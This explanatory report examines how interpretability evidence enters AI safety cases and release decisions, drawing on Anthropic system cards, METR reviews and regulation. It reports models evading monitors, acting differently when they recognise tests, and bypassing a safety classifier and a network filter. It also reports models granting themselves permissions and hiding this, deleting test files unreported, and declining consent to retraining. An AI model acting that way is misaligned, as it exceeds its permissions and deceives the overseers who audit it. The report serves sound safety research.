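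This argument barely relied on interpretability. Anthropic stated that it had made no significant use of interpretability tools when it audited the model. It gave some credit to expected future progress, reasoning that better methods for comparing the internals of two models would make it harder for Opus 4 to corrupt a successor unnoticed. However, it rated this as a weak safeguard. It also wrote that it would have wanted more evidence from the model's internals if it had not already released similar models without trouble.

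Most of the evidence that the model couldn't hide its reasoning came from what it wrote. In one test, it had to complete a harmful side task without making a monitoring model suspicious. It succeeded in 26% of attempts when it could reason privately, but in none when the monitor could read its reasoning. In those attempts, the model kept mentioning the side task despite instructions not to, which gave it away.

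METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had access to an unredacted version of Anthropic's report and to other internal evidence. In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR agreed that the risk was very low but disputed parts of the argument. Its main objection was that a model might pursue bad aims, or recognise a test, without writing this down. Training could have encouraged this. Anthropic had first told METR that it had put negligible training pressure on the model's written reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised the report.

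An interpretability tool could in principle fill this gap, because it doesn't depend on what the model writes. If Anthropic had found a feature in Opus 4 like the one in the coding model, with evaluation awareness among its possible labels, that finding would have been directly relevant to METR's doubt about the alignment tests. METR accepted the overall conclusion without such evidence, largely because the model's abilities were limited and earlier models had behaved as expected. Neither reason will hold indefinitely as models improve.

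METR also thought the evidence from model organisms might be overstated. The two auditing studies that Anthropic cited used the same kind of planted flaw, which was broad, common and easy to trigger, so finding it was weak evidence that the audit would catch rarer or subtler problems. In a separate review, an internal Anthropic team also endorsed the assessment of the risk but disagreed with some of the framing.

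In January 2026, Anthropic reported a further test of its audit methods. A human auditor working with an AI agent examined five models, three trained to sabotage the company and two benign, without knowing which were which. The auditor put the probability that a model was a saboteur above 97% for each of the three saboteurs and below 50% for each benign model. But the saboteurs didn't try to hide, so the test shows that the audit works in an easy case. It doesn't answer METR's concern about subtle misbehaviour.

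### Why three separate arguments did not work

Anthropic originally planned a different structure, which Bowman (2025) describes in the talk *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*. The plan was to make three largely independent arguments: that the model was not capable of catastrophic sabotage, that it did not intend any, and that the company would notice and stop an attempt. Interpretability would have supported the argument about intentions.

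A safety case built on three arguments, each sufficient on its own, is much less reliable if all three can fail for the same reason. If each argument has a 10% chance of being wrong and the errors are independent, all three are wrong only 0.1% of the time. But suppose half of each 10% comes from a single shared cause, such as a model that is better at deception than anyone realised and could hide its abilities, pass the alignment tests and avoid the monitors. All three arguments would then be wrong about 5% of the time, fifty times as often.

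Bowman gives more practical reasons for dropping the plan. Without monitoring, current models are already capable enough to do considerable harm through simple sabotage. The argument about intentions almost works, since Bowman is fairly convinced that the models have no hidden malicious aims, but nobody can rule out that an unusual context will occasionally make a model behave abnormally. No leading developer had all the monitoring needed for an argument based on control. In an early test, Anthropic's monitor for internal coding sessions caught half of the simulated subtle attacks at a false-alarm rate of about 0.1%.

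The team instead made a few dozen smaller claims and argued separately for each pathway how those claims combined. This took about six months and required information from hundreds of people, much of it about who would notice strange behaviour and how quickly they would respond. Bowman says the team also identified an interpretability method that could have made part of the case much stronger, but which the company had not been prioritising.

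This structure gives interpretability a different weight in each pathway. Some kinds of sabotage require a model to act badly repeatedly in unrelated conversations, for example by doing slightly poor work whenever it helps with safety research. A model would need a stable aim to do that, so evidence about its general aims matters a lot. But a model could leak confidential information in a single conversation. Anthropic considered leaks the least well-controlled pathway, and rated the evidence about the model's aims there as only moderate. A probe that monitors every conversation would probably help more with leaks than a one-time audit. The coding model's developer should make the same distinction, because a single hidden backdoor and a habit of concealing small mistakes are different risks, and learning what one feature means might resolve only one of them.

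### What understanding a mechanism leaves open

Safety engineers have used safety cases for decades as a way of thinking about a system from early development until after its release. By this standard, the pilot report came late, five months after Anthropic released Opus 4 in May 2025. An early start is especially useful for interpretability because most of the preparation has to happen before release. A developer that knows it will have to argue about concealment can collect known examples of it while training the model, keep the earlier versions that some methods need for comparison, and avoid training against the features it plans to monitor.

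Safety engineering also gives a reason to doubt that a complete explanation of a model would settle whether to release it. Suppose the coding model's developer proved that the feature represents role-play. The model might still write careless code if a user's prompt led it to play a careless programmer. The harm would depend on who used the code and who checked it. The loss of 0 for role-play in the developer's table is therefore an assumption about the world outside the model, and no study of the model's activations could confirm it. Conversely, a model that sometimes conceals small mistakes might be acceptable for code that people test thoroughly before using it.

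People also approve many things without understanding how they work. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone explained its main effect, because its effects in past patients were a good guide to its effects in new ones. The case for interpretability is strongest where that kind of evidence fails. A model, unlike a drug, may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. Interpretability evidence is therefore most useful in a safety case when it supports the step from behaviour in tests to behaviour in use, and it should appear at that step, next to the claims about users and safeguards.

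### Recording doubts

In assurance practice, a reason to doubt part of an argument is called a defeater. It may contradict a claim directly, cast doubt on the evidence, or show that the claim doesn't follow from the evidence. The writer of the case lists the defeaters next to the claim they challenge and states what would resolve each one. METR similarly recommended that Anthropic identify which evidence, if wrong, would change the conclusion.

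In part of the pilot report, Anthropic already did this by listing the claims its conclusion depended on, each with an example of something that would undermine it.

| Claim | What would undermine it |
|---|---|
| The audit methods can find dangerous goals in models like Opus 4 | A study of model organisms shows that such a model can get past all of them |
| The tests of deceptive abilities are good enough | A new method more than halves the model's failure rate on one of them |
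| Many people and systems can see what the model does | Fewer than 25 technical staff can see its behaviour in a setting where a pathway clearly applies |

Anthropic used the full list to decide which later models the report covered. Claude Opus 4.1 met the conditions, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 did not, partly because both showed more evaluation awareness. Anthropic could exclude them from the argument because this awareness might have distorted the tests, without having to prove that it had.

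An explanation set is easy to turn into a list of defeaters, because every label other than the preferred one is a possible defeater. For the coding model, the claim might be that its summaries describe its edits accurately in ordinary use.

| Doubt | What it threatens | What could resolve it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| The feature represents concealment | The claim itself | At least 12 known concealment features, none of which gives the steering result | Open: 2%, but possibly 18% |
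| The feature represents evaluation awareness | The step from tests to ordinary use | A comparison of summaries and edits in sessions with ordinary users | Open: 9% |
| The right explanation is not on the list | The explanation set | New candidates from someone outside the team, and tests of them | Open |
| The calibration features were easier to label than this one | The stated coverage | Calibration on randomly chosen features that testing flagged | Open |
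| The steering result depends on one setting | The steering test | The same result at several strengths | Resolved |

The developer can mark a doubt as resolved, open or accepted. Accepting a doubt means a named person has decided the release can go ahead despite it and has given a reason. Without the "accepted" category, people are tempted to call a doubt resolved when they have only decided to proceed despite it.

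### Stating confidence

The simplest measure of confidence is the number of doubts resolved, which here is one out of five. Counting is transparent and needs no probabilities, but it treats all doubts alike. If the developer resolved every doubt except concealment, the score would be four out of five even though the most dangerous possibility would still be open.

Verbal grades such as Anthropic's "weak", "moderate" and "strong" can take importance into account, and they avoid false precision when nobody has the data for a number. Anthropic wrote that it did not understand the pathways well enough to agree on a precise probability. But there is no rule for combining grades, so if two readers disagree about whether two moderate safeguards amount to a strong one, neither can show that the other is wrong. This leaves room for a biased writer or a capable model to influence the result.

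Probabilities can be combined, even when the errors are connected. If a claim needs several smaller claims to be true, the chance that it fails is at most the sum of their chances of failing:

$$P(\text{claim fails}) \le \sum_i P(\text{part } i \text{ fails}).$$

To use this, the developer of the coding model could stop arguing that role-play is the right label and write an argument that covers each label in the set. For a restricted release, it might look like this:

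- A restricted release will cause a loss of no more than 30.
  - The right label is role-play, evaluation awareness or concealment. The evidence is the 95% explanation set.
  - The loss is at most 30 whichever of these is right.
    - Under role-play it is about 8, from lost use.
    - Under evaluation awareness it is about 12, because staff review edits made for ordinary customers as well as tests.
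    - Under concealment it is at most 30, because few customers have access and review limits the damage.

Suppose the developer allows for a 5% chance that the right label is missing and a 4% chance that one of the loss estimates is too low. The claim then has at most a 9% chance of failing, even if the two errors tend to occur together. The 5% is probably too low for a feature that testers picked because it looked odd, but a reviewer can see where that number enters the calculation and replace it with a higher one. With 15%, the limit would be 19%.

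This argument doesn't depend on any single label being correct, so the developer doesn't have to resolve the ambiguity before acting. It depends instead on the restrictions working, which the developer can test with planted faults and real customers. The same kind of argument doesn't work for a full release, where the loss under concealment is 100, so the developer would have to rule out concealment to defend one.

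The case also needs to state when it expires, because an explanation may no longer hold after further training. In the pilot report, Anthropic required a new audit of almost any newly fine-tuned model before wide use. It exempted small patches that used less than 5% of the original fine-tuning computation and that it did not expect to change the model's alignment. That exemption may be too broad for an argument that relies on what a feature means. Continued training easily broke Dingeto's probes, so the developer should at least rerun the steering test and recalibrate the explanation set after every patch.

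## How AI developers have used such evidence in release decisions

When Anthropic announces a model, it publishes a system card that describes how it tested the model and what it found. Several of its 2026 system cards report evidence from the model's internals alongside the behavioural results. Readers can check which tool the company used, what the tool returned, how clear the result was, what the company concluded and whether the release changed. These cases all come from one developer, so they may not be typical of the industry.

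Interpretability tools helped Anthropic find faults in training, explain odd behaviour and judge how far to trust its tests. But when the company restricted a model or raised its estimate of the risk, it cited reasons other than interpretability evidence.

### Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 appeared in February, three months before Fraser-Taliente and colleagues published a full account of the natural language autoencoder the auditors used.

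The tool's clearest success was in tracing a bug. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic or Spanish. The message that got a Russian answer mentioned vodka, but the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed the word to "champagne", and the tool's descriptions of the activations referred to Russian before the word appeared. In five such transcripts, the descriptions named the right language well before the model switched to it, and hardly ever named another. The researchers suspected that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with an answer left in the original language, and they confirmed this by finding such examples in the training data. The descriptions alone would not have been enough, because they could have been inventions.

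The evidence about evaluation awareness had no such check. During the audit, Anthropic steered the model away from evaluation awareness on nine alignment evaluations, at strengths of up to a tenth of the average size of an activation. On six of the nine, the model showed almost no awareness, stated or unstated, even without steering. On the other three, both stated and unstated awareness fell steadily as the steering got stronger. The six low readings are weak evidence that the model's good behaviour on those evaluations was not due to its recognising a test, because the same tool missed suspicions that the model had written down in the blackmail test.

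Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concluded that the tool can detect unstated awareness, but they report no effect on the release. They planned to add checks for unstated awareness to future audits, which suggests that models did not yet have to pass such a check to be approved.

### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic gave its next model, Claude Mythos Preview, only to a small number of partners, for defensive cybersecurity. Anthropic's *System Card* (April 2026) explains that the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers without human help. It also says that the company's safety policy did not require the restriction. Findings about the model's internals were not the reason either, although the card devotes about 30 pages to them.

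Anthropic used sparse autoencoder features to search the model's training transcripts. It found features for a list of worrying concepts, such as deception, distress and reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task as intended). It then sampled transcripts during training and flagged any in which a feature's highest activation was in the top 1% relative to a calibration set. A Claude model grouped the flagged transcripts, and the company discarded groups in which the feature was active for an uninteresting reason, such as the model writing fiction. People reviewed the most worrying of the remaining groups.

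For each feature, the 1% threshold flags about 1% of transcripts like those in the calibration set, whether or not any of them contain misconduct, so it isn't an error rate. Together, 20 independent features would flag about 18%. That is acceptable when the search is used only to choose which transcripts people should read.

In one flagged episode, a bug left the model without a tool for deleting files, so it emptied them instead. A feature labelled "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" was active while it considered this. The solution was valid, but Anthropic worried that rewarding it could teach the model to ignore implied restrictions even when it represented doing so as wrong. A reviewer judging only the result would probably have approved the episode, so the feature added useful information. Anthropic sometimes fixed training problems that the search uncovered, but it never used the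 features directly as a training signal.

In other episodes, the company drew stronger conclusions about what the model was thinking. The table lists these conclusions separately from the tools' output. All five episodes come from early versions of the model.

| What the model did | What the tools returned | What Anthropic inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Searched a running program's memory for credentials it lacked | Features for security risks and risky code; descriptions such as "longshot" and "risky" | The model represented the action as possibly unsafe, but there was no clear evidence that it knew the action was wrong |
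| Tried to get round a safety classifier that had blocked a dangerous setting | Features for evasion, secrecy and policy violations; descriptions of the workaround as legitimate | The model registered that it was avoiding a check but did not think this was wrong |
| Gave itself extra permissions with code that then deleted itself | Features for manipulation and concealment; a description reading "cleanup to avoid detection" | The model covered up a rule violation |
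| Came across a forbidden answer and used it | No worrying features during the search that exposed the answer; features for cheating and avoiding suspicion afterwards | The exposure was an accident, but the concealment was deliberate |
| Deleted a test file and did not report it | Descriptions of a grader on about 10% of tokens; no sparse autoencoder feature for a grader | The model was reasoning about a grader, and the sparse autoencoder missed it |

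The self-deleting code, like the case of the invented coding model, has a harmless explanation. In a comment, the model wrote that the deletion would keep later file comparisons clean, which Anthropic accepts as technically plausible. Two tools pointed to concealment instead, but they were not independent, since both read the same activations. The developer should correct the behaviour under either explanation, because the model had no right to the extra permissions.

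The tools disagreed about the blocked setting and the deleted file. For the blocked setting, Anthropic accepted both results and found an interpretation that fitted them. For the deleted file, it trusted the descriptions, as it generally does when they mention a concept at many tokens, and suggested that the sparse autoencoder was too small to have learned the feature. However, the prompt had told the model that most of its reward came from making failing tests pass, so the descriptions may show only that the model had read its instructions. Anthropic did not test whether the reasoning about a grader affected what the model did.

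Evidence from the model's internals added less in the case of the forbidden answer. The model wrote in its reasoning that its confidence interval should look "tight but not implausibly tight", so a careful reader could have found the deception without interpretability tools. The internal evidence did support the claim that the exposure was accidental, but that claim relies on a tool finding nothing.

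### Steering risky features in Mythos Preview

Anthropic also steered some of these features. Surprisingly, both strengthening and weakening the "unsafe and risky code" feature made the model search for credentials less often. Strengthening did so because the model more often refused to continue, and weakening did so because the model kept to ordinary methods. In some other settings, moderate strengthening increased the bad behaviour, and stronger steering reduced it.

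According to Anthropic, such features represent both a risky action and the fact that it is bad, so weak steering makes the action more likely, while strong steering triggers a refusal. An analyst who tried only one strength could therefore conclude that the feature causes the behaviour or prevents it, depending on the strength. The steering test on the invented coding model could have misled its developer in the same way if the developer had not repeated it at several strengths.

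In another experiment, Anthropic cut off real coding sessions just before the model did something destructive, such as deleting files without being asked, then let it continue under different kinds of steering. Steering towards "peaceful" or "relaxed" made the model deliberate less and act destructively more often. Steering towards frustration or a "cautious" personality had the opposite effect. These effects would have been hard to guess from behaviour alone. But the model's internals did not help much in explaining how training had changed such behaviour. In some cases, the company learned more by searching the training data for key phrases.

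### Evaluation awareness in Mythos Preview

Much of Anthropic's alignment testing is automated auditing, in which another AI model plays out scenarios with the model under test. After removing transcripts in which the scenario itself mentioned testing, the company looked for evaluation awareness by generating descriptions of the model's activations at the start of its turns. A judge found no awareness in 83.0% of turns and some awareness in 7.6%, most of it unstated, and could not confidently classify the other 9.4%. Even if every confident classification was correct, the true share could be anywhere from 7.6% to 17.0%. In 465 real coding sessions, only 7 of about 2,700 turns (0.3%) showed awareness, though few of those sessions would have involved stakes as high as the audit's.

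The figure also depends on the unit counted, so a developer could quote 7.6%, 29% or "most" from the same data. About 29% of separate conversations contained some unstated awareness of being tested. So did most of the complete investigations, which can include several conversations and sometimes end with an open discussion of the test. A probe for evaluation awareness agreed only weakly with the descriptions.

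To find out whether the awareness affected behaviour, Anthropic steered an early version of the model away from the concepts of recognising a test, being monitored, and behaving differently when observed. It used a steering strength of 0.1, where 1 is the average size of an activation in the middle layer, because stronger steering led to odd outputs. Misaligned behaviour increased moderately, with the largest increase in helping users with harmful requests. No transcript scored above 4 out of 10 for deception.

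Even with this steering, the model misbehaved less than Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did without it. This comparison is probably the most useful for a release decision, because it relates the doubt about testing to models people already use. It isn't conclusive, since steering at this strength may leave much of the model's awareness of being tested in place.

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), the separate risk report on Mythos Preview, rates the overall risk as very low but higher than for previous models. Anthropic says it bases its judgement of the model's alignment mainly on its audit, internal use, checks on training, experience with earlier models and tests of the model's ability to act covertly. Among these sources, evidence from the model's internals appears only as part of the audit. Elsewhere, Anthropic says it is "further reassured" by the limited interpretability work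 it has done on recent models, which makes that work supporting evidence in safety-case terms.

Anthropic carried out the internal analyses on early versions of the model, which differed somewhat from the final version that partners received. It had not observed the cover-ups in the final version and believed that destructive behaviour was much rarer and less severe there. It based this assessment on behaviour, and the explanations found in the early versions may not apply to the final one.

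### Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5

In June 2026, Anthropic released one model in two forms. It released Claude Fable 5 to the general public with safeguards that block risky work in fields such as biology and cybersecurity, and Claude Mythos 5 to a small number of trusted partners without the relevant safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two attributes this split to the model's capabilities.

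By then, the company had moved from sampling transcripts to running probes on every transcript during most of the later stage of training. A Claude agent with a natural language autoencoder then investigated worrying transcripts, instructed to look for places where the model's internals did not match its stated reasoning. Because the search targeted mismatches, it is a good way to find them, but the examples don't show how common they are.

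In one example, the model's instructions forbade direct internet access, and a filter had rejected its first attempt to fetch a web page. The model wrote that it would check whether the network was reachable. It then split the address into fragments the filter would not recognise. The descriptions called this a trick to bypass the filter, but they added little because there is hardly any other reason to split an address this way.

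The model's internals were more informative in another example, where it described an image in detail although the conversation contained only a placeholder. Its answer alone could not show whether it was confused or making things up. The descriptions of its internals repeatedly referred to fabrication, which suggests that it was being dishonest rather than failing to notice that the image was missing.

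In a third case, a probe for boredom flagged a transcript in which the model had found the finished solution to its task in the project's history. The model used the solution and did not mention this in its final report. The transcript was informative whether or not the model was bored, which shows that a probe can be useful even if its label is inaccurate.

Anthropic cautions that the descriptions can be invented, and that on their own they show only that the model associates its situation with a concept, not that it is reasoning about the concept or acting on it. In the executive summary, the company omits this caution and says its interpretability analyses indicate that the model is aware, while taking reckless or destructive actions, that they are transgressive. A board member who read only the summary would think the evidence was clearer than the researchers' caveats allow.

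Anthropic was more careful with a conversation about retraining. The model declined to consent to retraining but calmly ruled out sabotage, while the descriptions of its activations included "weighing sabotage" and a reference to its developer as an adversary. Anthropic noted that the conversation was about the model's autonomy, so the tool might have produced such phrases even if the model had not adopted the ideas. It also noted that the model showed no serious resistance in this conversation or in Anthropic's other tests.

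### Awareness of being graded

Anthropic's most thorough investigation was of grader awareness, a model's recognition that something will score its work during training. The researchers sampled descriptions from each coding transcript, much as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had done for evaluation awareness. They separated cases where the model only recognized that a grader existed from cases where it seemed to consider how to exploit one. The second kind occurred almost only in training tasks that Anthropic had already classified as easy to exploit. Probes supported this result, but sparse autoencoders did not detect grader awareness. In the easily exploited tasks, both kinds became more common as training progressed.

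The researchers then steered the model away from grader awareness on a sample of those tasks. It became less likely to present small decisions as judgement calls, advertise its own good conduct, or announce that it had followed instructions. It also received less reward for its behaviour. The model therefore seems to have learned some of these habits to please a grader, but they are mostly stylistic.

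When the researchers made the training prompts more realistic, the same habits became less common. Measured grader awareness fell only modestly, so something else about the prompts must also encourage them. Grader awareness was low in real coding sessions.

Anthropic concluded that the findings were no cause for concern about the model's alignment, and it did not change training in direct response to concerns about grader awareness. The version it studied differed from the final Mythos 5 in important ways, so the findings are only indirect evidence about the released model.

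### When measures of evaluation awareness disagree

For Mythos 5, Anthropic measured evaluation awareness in three main ways. The first was the share of 300 sampled tokens whose descriptions referred to a test. The second was a combined score from three probes,

$$s = \frac{1}{3}\sum_{k=1}^{3}\frac{m_k-\mu_k}{\sigma_k},$$

where $m_k$ is the highest score of probe $k$ on the sampled tokens, and $\mu_k$ and $\sigma_k$ are the mean and standard deviation of that highest score in real coding sessions. A score of 0 means that a transcript looks like an average real session. The third was to ask the model afterwards how likely it was that the conversation had been a test.

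All three measures separated tests from real use and rose when the scenario was more suspicious, but they correlated only weakly with one another. They disagreed most on the most realistic tests, which the company had built from real coding sessions. Probe scores for these tests were similar to those for real sessions, but the other two measures were markedly higher for the tests. Whether these tests seemed real to the model therefore depends on which measure one trusts. Anthropic suggests that the measures may capture different aspects of awareness, or that some may be noisy or flawed, but does not determine which explanation is correct.

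Anthropic doesn't know how much evaluation awareness would be acceptable. Some test scenarios, such as a request to buy weapons-grade nuclear material, are bound to look suspicious. If a model would also classify the same situation as a test in real use, its behaviour in the test is still a good guide to how it would behave there. Anthropic cannot check this because it has no reliable source of real conversations with similar stakes.

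The company again used steering to look for effects on behaviour, this time in 200 scenarios. The steering strength was 0.01, a tenth of that used for Mythos Preview, so the sizes of the effects in the two models are not comparable. Steering away from the concept of behaving differently when observed made the model mention tests less and misbehave more. For example, it more often accepted claims of authority that it could not verify. In many of the most affected transcripts, the model identified a problem in its written reasoning but went ahead anyway. Anthropic suggests that awareness of a test may affect whether the model acts on its concerns more than whether it notices them.

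There are two reasons to be careful with this result. First, the company also steered the model with arbitrary vectors, such as the difference between a train arriving and a train leaving, and describes their effect on misbehaviour as comparable or smaller. If some were comparable, part of the increase may come simply from disturbing the model. Second, the other two awareness vectors had weaker and less consistent effects.

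The second reason comes from two outside critics, Aranguri and Bloom. In work published by Goodfire, they found that one of the vectors, based on the difference between a test and a conversation, may also make a model friendlier and more conversational. An increase in compliance could then come from friendliness rather than from anything to do with tests. Anthropic replied that its own experiments supported the finding, that some confounding like this is probably unavoidable, and that it compares several vectors for this reason. The Opus 4.6 audit used a similar vector, so the objection probably applies there too.

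Anthropic remained fairly confident that it could detect major alignment problems in Mythos 5, and gave four reasons. It had realistic data for testing the model's use inside the company. Earlier models had behaved after release much as the tests predicted. Steering had only a limited effect on behaviour. The fourth, more speculative reason was that extreme situations might make a model suspicious even when they are real. Only the third reason depends on the model's internals, so the conclusion could hold without it.

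### The newest models and their critics

Later models distinguish tests from real use at least as well. In the system card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports that the model's internals seem largely able to distinguish the two, with only modest effects on behaviour so far. The newest models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, again share one underlying model. According to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Anthropic made Fable available to all users on 9 November and offered Mythos to organisations that apply for access.

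The system card for these models uses a different measure, in which an investigator with interpretability tools reviews each audit transcript and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the internal evidence connects the model's awareness of a test to a concrete choice it made. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2 reached that level, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. Anthropic released Mythos 5.2, the model with the highest share.

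cheema argues that the wording leaves it unclear how common evaluation awareness is, and that Anthropic says little or nothing about whether the awareness makes the model behave better or worse, or by how much. The second complaint is more serious. Suppose that 2% of the audit transcripts contained misbehaviour, which is an invented figure. If awareness affected the model's choices in 43% of transcripts, and nobody knows how, the rate without awareness could be anywhere from 0 to 45%. The steering experiments on earlier models at least tried to narrow this range.

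An outside test suggests that the effect may now be large. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task designed to tempt them to cheat. Adding a line that identified the task as part of a benchmark on agents' behaviour reduced cheating by Fable 5.2 from 34% to 7% of attempts, but by Fable 5.1 only from 57% to 53%. peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative. peralice also told the models outright that they were being tested, which is different from models coming to suspect it themselves.

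Announcing a test shows how much awareness changes behaviour, which the internal scores don't measure. Between versions 5.1 and 5.2, the share of transcripts with a high awareness score rose by 8 percentage points, while the effect of announcing a test rose from 4 points to 27. The two results come from different tasks, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a developer can't estimate the effect of awareness on behaviour from how often awareness occurs.

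peralice also found that Fable 5.2 hardly ever cheated in most of the other tempting tasks, and at first suspected that the graders were wrong when they reported cheating. On closer reading, the model had lied about the numbers in its own code. On an ordinary benchmark task with exploitable flaws, it cheated as well. A developer that tested only with obvious temptations could therefore have concluded that the problem was nearly solved.

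### What changed Anthropic's decisions

In most of these cases, evidence from the model's internals confirmed or explained behaviour that Anthropic could already see, as when Anthropic used it to trace the answers in Russian to bad training data. Sometimes it revealed something new, such as grader awareness, which was almost always unstated. Anthropic would have missed most of it by reading only the model's answers. Anthropic studied grader awareness at length and decided that it mattered little.

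The documents describe no case in which alarming evidence from a model's internals outweighed its good behaviour. Anthropic tends to accept a worrying description of the internals when the model's actions support it, and to discount one when they don't, as with the talk of sabotage in the retraining conversation. This is reasonable for a tool that produces false details. But it means the tool can't help the company detect a model that behaves well in every test and intends harm, which is when evidence from internals would be most valuable.

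Interpretability evidence plays a limited part in Anthropic's formal argument about risk. In its August 2026 edition, the company's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that severe, unknown misalignment across a model's behaviour is very unlikely. It supports this with four claims, based on experience with earlier models, attempts to deliberately train misaligned models, how the company trained the models in question, and the alignment assessment. The interpretability work is part of the alignment assessment. The report also lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

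Anthropic did change its risk rating in response to behaviour. In the September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, it raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from very low to low, saying that recent disclosures of incidents in cybersecurity evaluations had made it less certain. The rating was still low three weeks later in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5. The company released all three models despite the higher rating.

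## What auditors and regulators can ask for and check

Anthropic itself made the judgements in its system cards. Whether anyone else can check such judgements depends on what the law requires developers to disclose and what access outside evaluators have negotiated.

### Legal duties to explain a system

The EU's AI Act requires companies that provide high-risk AI systems, such as software for screening job applicants, to prepare technical documentation. Under Annex IV, this documentation must cover "the general logic of the AI system and of the algorithms" and the technical measures that people need to interpret the system's outputs. Article 86(1) gives a person affected by certain automated decisions a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) quotes both provisions as amended by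 Regulation (EU) 2026/1744.

None of these passages mentions a model's internals or the chance that an explanation is wrong. A developer could try to meet the first requirement by describing how it designed and trained the system. If it files a circuit instead, the passages set no standard for how stable or accurate the circuit must be, so Mahale proposed a filing criterion.

The lack of a standard matters most for Article 86, because the person who receives the explanation can't check it. Mahale's program also produced a statement telling affected people which part of the input the model relied on. Even for the simplest form of this statement, which has only two possible versions, two specifications disagreed 39.5% of the time. The model was GPT-2 completing sentences about Mary and John, which is very different from hiring software, but if the result held there, a rejected applicant could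 get a different explanation depending on who did the analysis.

The invented coding model is probably not high-risk in itself. The EU has a voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose models like it. The version published in July 2025 requires signatories to explain to the EU's AI Office why a model's risks are acceptable, and to name the conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. A list of defeaters would suit this requirement well.

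California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments when they release a new frontier model, and to disclose how far outside evaluators were involved. It also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks. New York's RAISE Act, signed three months later, requires large developers to publish their safety protocols and report safety incidents within 72 hours. Suppose the coding model's hidden faults could contribute to a catastrophe. If the developer's summary mentioned only role-play while its records put the probability of concealment as high as 18%, a regulator could reasonably ask whether the summary was misleading.

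### Making interpretability research auditable

A regulator that asks for good explanations of a model also needs someone who can judge them. Lan, Oozeer and colleagues argue in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) that the field has no standard way to do this. Their main example is the dispute over small networks trained on group operations. The first two papers in that dispute both passed peer review, but their methods differed too much for anyone to compare the results directly. A hospital facing a similar dispute over a model it was considering would have no good basis for choosing between the two explanations.

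Lan and colleagues want review to continue after publication. They propose a public platform for replications, negative results and unfinished experiments, which researchers now scatter across forum threads and private messages. Anyone could propose a guideline, such as a test that every circuit should pass, and others would attach evidence for or against it. Professional auditors could adopt the guidelines that the evidence supported. Software would also record which assumptions and experiments each claim depends on. If someone refuted an assumption, everyone following a claim that relied on it would get a warning.

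The guidelines they offer so far are general, but an auditor can already use them.

| Common problem | Check that Lan and colleagues suggest | How it could apply to the coding model |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers show only favourable examples | Test on random or complete data and report failures | Read randomly chosen sessions in which the feature was active |
| Nobody tried the method where it should fail | Run it on a random model or scrambled labels | See whether the tool gives confident labels to random directions |
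| The evidence is only a correlation | Intervene on the model | Repeat the steering test |
| A feature misses some cases of its concept | Measure how many known cases it catches | Try the feature on known cases of role-play |
| Steering works only in familiar settings | Steer on varied benchmarks | Steer on prompts unlike ordinary coding requests |

They also describe a formal check on circuits, called minimality. Let $F_D(M,C)$ measure how far a circuit $C$ departs from the behaviour of the whole model $M$ on a dataset $D$. A circuit is minimal if removing any component $k$ makes the match worse:

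$$F_D(M, C \setminus \{k\}) > F_D(M, C) \quad \text{for every } k \in C.$$

A circuit that passes has no spare parts, but it may still be one of many circuits that work.

A checklist can make poor work look rigorous. Lan and colleagues agree that passing one shouldn't count as proof, and say that nobody should rely on an audit system until people have tested and refined it in practice. Their platform has no users yet. They also acknowledge that exhaustive checks on the largest models would take too much computation. The proposal suits open models better than private ones, because anyone can rerun an experiment on GPT-2, but only people with the developer's permission can rerun one on an unreleased model.

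### What access outside evaluators have

That permission used to be narrow. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from the company's contracts with outside testers. The testers needed OpenAI's written approval before publishing, and anything they produced with an unreleased model counted as confidential. OpenAI did let several of them read a model's raw written reasoning.

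The terms have loosened since then. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR would get "employee-like access" and that METR would publish its risk assessments. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that the company can't veto the six evaluators' conclusions, but EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that it can require them to redact certain sensitive findings.

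*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) examines how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that it could help other developers. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. Readers therefore have to trust METR's interpretation of evidence they can't see. They know this only because METR had negotiated the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's findings depended on it.

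Auditors with deeper access may be able to publish less of their evidence. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their best internal models, including the models' raw written reasoning. METR said that, except where the report notes otherwise, no redacted information was important to its conclusions. But the two assessments covered different subjects, so access may not explain the difference.

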